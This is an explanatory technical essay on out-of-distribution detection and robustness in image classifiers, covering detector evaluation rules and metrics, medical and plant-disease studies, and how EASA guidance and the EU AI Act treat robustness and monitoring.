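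The corruption test added Gaussian noise to the test images at five strengths and measured 22 detectors on a ResNet-18. More noise generally made detection worse. The exception was the nearest-neighbour score, which got better at rejecting non-food objects, pictures from public datasets and artificial images at the two highest noise levels, but not other foods.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that noise adds cues that separate novel images from familiar ones. An earlier detector, ODIN, makes small changes to its inputs for a similar reason. If Krumpl and colleagues are right, noise moves a glass shard's features further from those of the stored almonds than it moves another almond's features. Noise would then help only when the object already looks quite different from the almonds, which fits the lack of improvement on other foods.

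The test covers one kind of corruption, one task and one network design. FPR95 also resets the threshold at each noise level so that 95% of the familiar images pass. A factory would set its threshold once, while the camera was working properly, so the test doesn't show how many good almonds the machine would throw away after the camera became noisy. Krumpl and colleagues consider even a 5% loss of good items unacceptable in practice and recommend measuring detectors at a threshold that keeps 99% of them.

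### Should a detector reject a blurred dog?

Full-spectrum tests count every rejected blurred dog as a mistake. Other researchers count some or all of those rejections as correct. There are three rules in use, and they agree only about foxes and correctly labelled sharp dogs:

| Rule | Sharp dog, wrong breed | Blurred dog, right breed | Blurred dog, wrong breed | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every familiar class | accept | accept | accept | reject |
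| Reject whenever conditions have changed | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Reject whenever the classifier is wrong | reject | accept | reject | reject |

Yang, Zhou and Liu hold that a detector should accept images from every familiar class, as do Zhang and colleagues. Their best argument is that rejecting altered images wastes the classifier's robustness. A developer may work hard to make a network recognise blurred Shiba Inus, but users don't benefit if the detector rejects the images. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog an unknown object.

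But the person would also label the altered image correctly. If a network labels only 35% of altered images correctly, accepting all its answers would be hard to justify in a clinic. The argument for accepting them becomes stronger as classifiers become more robust.

Wang and colleagues argue for detecting changed conditions. A car's vision system trained on daytime pictures may encounter only familiar types of object at night, but it will probably perform worse, so the car needs a warning. They would prefer a classifier that stays accurate in the dark, but want detection because current classifiers lose accuracy there.

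In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to medical images. They trained networks to label skin lesions as benign or malignant using 25,266 photos without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photos that contained ink or colour charts. The hospital's records don't show which photos have these marks, so they can be identified only from the images. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, which is a good reason to flag these photos even though every lesion belongs to a familiar class.

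The detectors were unreliable at this because they were better at finding marks similar in colour to a skin lesion. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. Anthony and colleagues named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of a basketball team in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

The charts were also recoloured digitally, because photos with red marks might differ from photos with black ones in other ways. Changing red, orange and yellow charts to black made most detectors worse, and charts recoloured to match an average lesion were easier to detect than the blackened ones. On the original photos of ink and charts, AUROC fell from similar to dissimilar colours by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that use internal features and 1.5 points for those that use the network's outputs.

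In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, and tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect small squares added to the images. AUROC was about 6 points higher for the brightest squares than for the darkest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, AUROC for dark squares rose by about 4 points.

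A likely explanation is that lesions vary a lot in colour, so the network's features spread widely in the directions that represent it. A large change in colour then adds little to the Mahalanobis distance. Consistent with this, features that distinguished ink colours tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47). Ignoring the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between colours. Varying the colours of the training images did not reliably narrow it, and strong variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

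The study therefore supports flagging changed conditions but casts doubt on using today's detectors to do it. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy and the detector's AUROC were only weakly correlated (r = 0.39), so the detector does not reliably flag the photos most likely to be misclassified. Rejecting every marked photo would also discard many correct labels, since a 20-point drop in accuracy means one extra mistake in every five photos.

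Whether an alteration counts as a changed condition (covariate shift) or a new class (semantic shift) can depend on the classifier's label list. Anthony and colleagues count ink on a photo of skin as covariate shift because the lesion keeps its diagnosis. They count ink on a pill in a factory photo as semantic shift because the network's classes are types of defect and ink is a new type of defect.

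The third rule, rejecting every image the classifier gets wrong, is the most directly tied to harm. A wrong breed name harms a user of the dog-breed site whether the cause is blur, an unusual pose or a photo of a fox. Averly and Chao (2023) take this view in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* also argues for it.

One reply is that people sometimes want to find new classes for their own sake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mention systems that collect examples of new objects to learn them. If such a system receives foxes mixed with mislabelled beagles, somebody has to sort them first. Another difficulty is that a label may be correct by luck. A network that guesses at random between benign and malignant is right about half the time. A detector that accepted exactly the correct guesses would meet the rule perfectly, but a doctor would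 surely want to know that the network could no longer read the images.

The third rule seems best for the dog-breed site, since users mainly want correct names. A hospital has more reason to flag changed conditions, because a new scanner can affect thousands of patients before anyone discovers which diagnoses were wrong.

### Measures that combine the two tasks

Under Averly and Chao's definition, the detector should accept an image x when the classifier's label f(x) equals the correct label y, and reject it otherwise. The correct decision therefore depends on the model, so a detector may need to accept a blurred photo of a dog for one network and reject it for another.

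This choice of definition greatly affects the figures. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested the MSP on corrupted familiar images and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 55.5% for rejecting novel classes and 80.8% for rejecting all errors, using the same images, networks and scores. The second figure is higher because misclassified corrupted images, which tend to have a low MSP, should be rejected under the second definition but accepted under the first.

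It also changes which detector is best. With ordinary familiar photographs, the MLS was 0.7 points better than the MSP at rejecting novel classes but 2.8 points worse at rejecting errors. The two scores ranked the novel images almost identically. The MLS gained its small lead by ranking mislabelled familiar images higher, which improves results on a test of novelty but worsens them on a test of errors.

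FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, also counts every error as something to reject. It covers ordinary mistakes, corrupted images and novel classes, and compares scores with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images that the classifier labels wrongly. Lowering the threshold to accept one more image at a time traces the curve.

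Suppose the dog-breed site receives three dogs that it labels correctly, a beagle that it labels a husky, and a fox. In order of score, they are two of the correctly labelled dogs, the fox, the third correctly labelled dog and the beagle. The risk after each image is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The average of these values is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), about 0.20. Moving the fox below the third correctly labelled dog lowers the AURC to 0.13, the best possible value with this classifier. A classifier that labelled the beagle correctly could lower it further, because AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

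Like other research on failure detection, FD-Shifts found that no newer detector beat the MSP overall. This may be partly because the MSP estimates whether the chosen label is right, while many newer scores are designed only to separate novel images from familiar ones.

AURC treats all errors alike, so swapping the fox and the beagle in the ranking leaves it at 0.20. Two detectors could have the same AURC even if one caught nearly all the classifier's mistakes on dogs but missed the foxes, and the other did the reverse. AURC also depends on the mixture of images, because every extra fox in the test adds an error.

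Wang and colleagues proposed outlier-aware accuracy (OAA) to combine the detection of covariate shift with robustness to it. At a given threshold,

OAA = (accepted images with the right label + rejected shifted images with a wrong label) / all images

The measure gives credit for rejecting a blurred dog only if the classifier got its breed wrong. It gives no credit for rejecting an ordinary photo, even one the classifier mislabeled, so it doesn't quite follow the third rule. The mean OAA is the average of this measure over many thresholds.

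A ResNet-50 with standard training had a mean OAA of 0.661 with the MSP and 0.658 with the MLS. The MLS was better at telling altered images from ordinary ones (by about six points of AUROC on ImageNet-R, for example), but flagging more of the altered images didn't raise the mean OAA, presumably because the classifier had labelled some of them correctly. Outlier exposure with a large collection of web photos lowered the mean OAA with the MSP to 0.623.

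OAA can hide the difference between a robust classifier and a good detector. Suppose two dog-breed sites each receive 50 sharp photos of dogs and 50 blurred ones, and both sites accept all the sharp photos and label them correctly.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred dogs labelled correctly and accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Blurred dogs labelled wrongly and rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Blurred dogs labelled wrongly and accepted | 10 | 10 |
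| OAA | 90% | 90% |

Site A has the more robust classifier, but its detector accepts every picture. Site B's classifier fails on most blurred dogs, but its detector rejects two thirds of the failures. Users of A get 90 correct names, while users of B get 70 correct names and 20 messages saying the site can't answer. If somebody uploads a fox, A will accept it, and B's OAA doesn't show whether B will too.

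Full-spectrum AUROC has a similar weakness, since it changes with the share of familiar images that are altered. In the example with normally distributed scores, it was 81% when half the dogs were blurred. The same detector would score 95% if a tenth were blurred and 67% if nine tenths were. A developer would learn more from accuracy on blurred dogs, the share of blurred dogs rejected and the share of foxes rejected than from any of these combined scores.

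## Why safety assessments keep the two apart

A safety assessment is the argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Published guidance often puts robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in different parts of that argument. However, the division doesn't always match the one between familiar and novel classes, and some guidance hardly separates robustness from detection.

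### Withstanding hazards and identifying them

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divide safety research on machine learning into four problems. Two of them are robustness, which means withstanding hazards, and monitoring, which means identifying them. (The others are alignment, which concerns models' objectives, and systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks.)

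*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* illustrates robustness mainly with a car that has to recognise a stop sign when it is tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, but ignore one printed on a shirt. To improve robustness, it proposes harder benchmarks, unusual training data and models that adapt to new conditions. It places calibration and the detection of anomalies, including novel classes, under monitoring. A detector should warn a human operator and avoid false alarms, because operators who get too many stop responding.

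This division sorts research by how the system responds rather than by what the image shows. A foggy road belongs under robustness if the car handles the fog and under monitoring if the car warns about it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want robust systems to endure "structurally novel events", and they mention detecting adversarial images under robustness. The split between robustness and monitoring therefore doesn't exactly match the split between familiar classes in bad conditions and novel classes.

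### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA (2024) addresses performance inside the ODD mainly through model testing, and inputs from outside it through the safety assessment. *CoDANN II*, a report EASA produced with the company Daedalean, also discusses out-of-distribution inputs under safety assessment.

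Inside the operational design domain, the developer has to verify that the model is stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. For inputs from outside the domain, EASA expects some combination of three measures: a monitor that detects them, functions that let the component keep working, and functions that keep the larger system safe if it can't. With a simple sensor, the monitor may only have to check that a reading lies within a fixed range. A range check doesn't work for images, so EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector.

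The same image can test either robustness or out-of-distribution detection, depending on the operational design domain (ODD) the developer declares. For example, if the ODD of a camera system that detects runways includes fog, the network has to find runways in fog; if not, a monitor has to detect the fog and alert the pilot. Checking the weather and light won't catch every novel object, because a motorway that looks like a runway may appear in perfect weather.

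EASA doesn't fully separate the two either. Its robustness objectives call for out-of-distribution test cases alongside snow and fog but don't specify what the model should output for them, so a developer would have to decide what counts as passing for novel objects.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In response to the EU AI Act, EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency opened a three-month consultation and planned a second proposal for 2026.

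### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers robustness and human oversight in separate articles. Article 15, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It also covers adversarial examples. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can monitor it and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

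Neither requirement distinguishes a familiar object in fog from a novel one. Either object could count as an anomaly under Article 14 or as an inconsistency in the environment under Article 15. Recital 75 of the Act lists "unexpected situations" among the things a robust system should withstand, and mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A system that hands over to a person whenever there is fog might therefore be robust under the Act, even if its classifier recognises nothing in fog. Researchers who test networks on ImageNet-C would say that classifier is not robust.

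Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't mention how often a system accepts novel inputs, but it directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures, which could include detection.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Aviation has its own rules, but the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft.

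### Hazards and remedies

Misnaming a blurred dog and misnaming a fox have different causes but may do the same harm. A driverless car may not brake if it mistakes something in its path for a shadow, whether that is a pedestrian in fog or a kind of vehicle that is not among its classes.

EASA's approach requires failures with more severe effects to be less likely. Severity depends on what happens after the wrong output, which the list of labels doesn't determine. Mistakes on images outside the listed classes need a different limit from mistakes on images within them only if one kind tends to do more harm. This could be true of a skin classifier whose labels leave out a rare but aggressive cancer.

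The remedies differ more clearly, because a better classifier helps only with familiar classes, while rejecting inputs can deal with mistakes on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. A hospital could send every poor scan to a radiologist instead of improving its classifier. But however well the classifier identifies the diseases on its list, it can't correctly label a disease that isn't on the list.

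Rejecting an input also requires somebody who can take over. The dog-breed site can print a message, and a pilot can take the controls if the warning comes early enough. A driverless car must keep interpreting the road at least until it stops, so it needs a robust classifier even if its detector is excellent.

Separate teams could work on improving robustness and detection, but their changes can interfere with each other. Outlier exposure made one CIFAR-10 network much worse on noisy pictures, and a team that measured only detection and clean accuracy would have approved that network.

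### Evidence and acceptance limits

The best reason for separate tests is that different evidence is available for each. If a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 foggy pictures in a random sample from the route a car will drive, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such pictures is below about 0.3%. Nobody can take a random sample of all the objects that might turn up in future. A developer can look for novel objects in past pictures, but if only 1% of pictures contain one, finding 1,000 such pictures means checking about 100,000, and next year's novel objects may be different.

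EASA asks developers to use test data that cover the whole operational design domain and to evaluate performance for every pair of its parameters. Ten parameters, such as visibility and the height of the sun, form 45 pairs. If each parameter has five settings, each pair has 25 combinations, which makes 1,125 in total. Testing them all is a lot of work but can be finished, whereas a list of novel objects would never be complete.

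The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the conditions that lower accuracy can't all be listed in advance either. For example, a hospital might not think to test for the ink marks that lowered accuracy in the Invisible Gorilla study.

Developers may also want separate limits, such as a minimum share of blurred dogs accepted and a maximum share of foxes accepted. With one score and one threshold, they can't control the two shares independently. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the blurred dogs also accepted 87% of the foxes. Two teams could each show that their own limit was achievable, even though no threshold would meet both.

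### A count for 100,000 images

To see how the rates combine, suppose a classifier and its detector receive 100,000 images. Of these, 95,000 are clean, 4,000 are degraded pictures of familiar classes, and 1,000 show novel classes.

| Images | Number | Accepted | Wrong outputs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95,000 | 90,250 (95%) | 3,610 (4% of accepted) | 4,750 |
| Degraded | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 700 (25% of accepted) | 1,200 |
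| Novel | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 400 (all accepted) | 600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 93,450 | 4,710 | 6,550 |

Each row of the next table changes one rate and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Wrong, clean | Wrong, degraded | Wrong, novel | All wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,610 | 700 | 400 | 4,710 | 6,550 |
| Errors on accepted clean images fall from 4% to 2% | 1,805 | 700 | 400 | 2,905 | 6,550 |
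| Errors on accepted degraded images fall from 25% to 10% | 3,610 | 280 | 400 | 4,290 | 6,550 |
| Accepted share of degraded images rises from 70% to 90% | 3,610 | 900 | 400 | 4,910 | 5,750 |
| Accepted share of novel images falls from 40% to 10% | 3,610 | 700 | 100 | 4,410 | 6,850 |

Most of the wrong outputs come from clean images because there are so many of them. Halving the error rate on clean images would remove 1,805 wrong outputs, while labeling every degraded image correctly and rejecting every novel one would together remove 1,100.

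That comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a wrong output for a novel image does 20 times as much harm as any other mistake, the original system causes 12,310 units of harm, 8,000 of them from novel images. Cutting the accepted share of novel images to 10% then removes 6,000 units, while halving the errors on clean images still removes 1,805.

In practice the rates would change together, because a developer who lowered the threshold to accept more degraded images would also accept more clean and novel ones. The newly accepted degraded images would have lower scores than those already accepted, so the classifier would probably mislabel more than 25% of them.

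No single figure determines the others. Suppose the error rate on accepted degraded images falls to 10%, but the detector now accepts 82% of novel images. The number of wrong outputs is still 3,610 + 280 + 820 = 4,710. An assessor who looked only at this total would not notice that the system had become more robust but now accepted twice as many novel images.

The number of novel images is also the hardest to estimate before the system is in use. If 5,000 arrived instead of 1,000, the original detector would accept 2,000 of them.

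### Judging a monitor by the errors it prevents

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and three colleagues argue against treating detection as a separate goal. They study runtime monitors, components that check a classifier's outputs during use and discard unsafe ones. In their view, a monitor should discard wrong outputs whatever caused them, and out-of-distribution detection is only a substitute for that goal. They call the real task "out-of-model-scope detection", where a model's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly.

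To find out how good the substitute is, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was possible because they knew where every test image came from. The in-distribution dataset was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers. They tested each dataset with three sets of novel classes, three changes of appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each combination, giving 54 tests in total.

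When the out-of-distribution pictures showed novel classes, the perfect detector never discarded a correct label, but in the median test it caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed the classifier's mistakes on in-distribution pictures. When the out-of-distribution pictures were altered or attacked images of familiar classes, the detector missed even more errors and also discarded many correct labels.

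An out-of-distribution detector can discard correct labels when it rejects altered images. In brightness tests, a ResNet-34 correctly labelled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of 2. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one.

The 93% figure also overstates how useful novelty detection would be in many real uses, because it depends on the proportion of novel images. If half the images are novel and the classifier labels 93.7% of the rest correctly, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of all errors, but few systems receive that many novel images.

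The count of 100,000 images gives a more realistic mixture. Suppose that 30% of the rejected clean images and half of the rejected degraded ones would have received wrong labels. Without any monitor, the classifier would then make 7,335 errors:

| Monitor | Errors prevented | Share of all errors | Correct labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect novelty detector | 1,000 | 14% | 0 |
| The imperfect detector in the example | 2,625 | 36% | 3,925 |

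The imperfect detector prevents more errors because it also rejects familiar images that the classifier would have mislabelled. However, it makes nearly 4,000 needless rejections, so the better choice depends on how burdensome a handover is.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or out-of-distribution pictures. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training pictures and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching out-of-distribution pictures. For the other five, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test itself, so those results show what the monitors could achieve under ideal tuning.

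The goal also affects how a developer should build a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats them as safe inputs. Across the 54 tests, removing misclassified pictures before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified rejections stayed at about 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts the same goal of rejecting wrong predictions and accepting correct ones.

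This is a strong argument for testing the classifier and its monitor as one system, since users receive only their combined output. Testing them together also avoids having to decide how much blur puts an image of a dog outside the distribution. A practical drawback is that the monitor's correct decisions depend on the classifier, so the developer has to repeat the assessment after every retraining. Guérin and colleagues reply that repeating it is easy with labelled test data.

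A more serious problem, as with AURC, is that a single figure can hide large differences between kinds of image. In the example, the overall figure is 36%, but it is 28% of the errors on clean images, 46% on degraded images and 60% on novel ones. An assessor can avoid this problem by testing the whole system once and reporting the errors for each kind of image separately. Guérin and colleagues favour including out-of-distribution images in such tests and note that research on catching errors rarely does so.

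### A test on apple leaves

A study of plant disease shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection in practice. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases, then tested whether several methods could reject pictures of cars, textures and flowers. Flowers are the hardest case, and also the most relevant because an orchard camera will often photograph them.

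In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies. The other columns give AUROCs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary training, energy score | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Independent output for each class | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
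| WOODS | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for novel images | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The ordinary classifier is accurate on leaves, but it tends to be more confident about flowers than about leaves. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the leaves, it also accepts every flower and every car. Across the table, accuracy varies by less than three points, while the AUROC for flowers varies by almost 60.

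Giving each class an independent output nearly doubled the AUROC for flowers, without training on any novel images. Unlike softmax probabilities, independent outputs can all be low at once.

Shah leaves the extra class out of the ranking and treats it as a rough upper limit, because it learns from labelled novel images. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning learn from the same 1,600 ImageNet-O pictures, so the exclusion is hard to justify. Another possible explanation for the nearly perfect AUROCs is that the familiar images are all photographs of apple leaves from one collection, which a network could learn to separate from everything else without learning much about disease. A pear leaf, or an apple leaf with an unlisted disease, would be a much harder test.

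The experiment measures clean accuracy and novelty detection, but not accuracy on blurred, badly lit or partly hidden leaves. Shah lists changing light and obstructed views among the conditions an orchard system would face, so a grower would need to test any of these networks separately under those conditions before relying on it.
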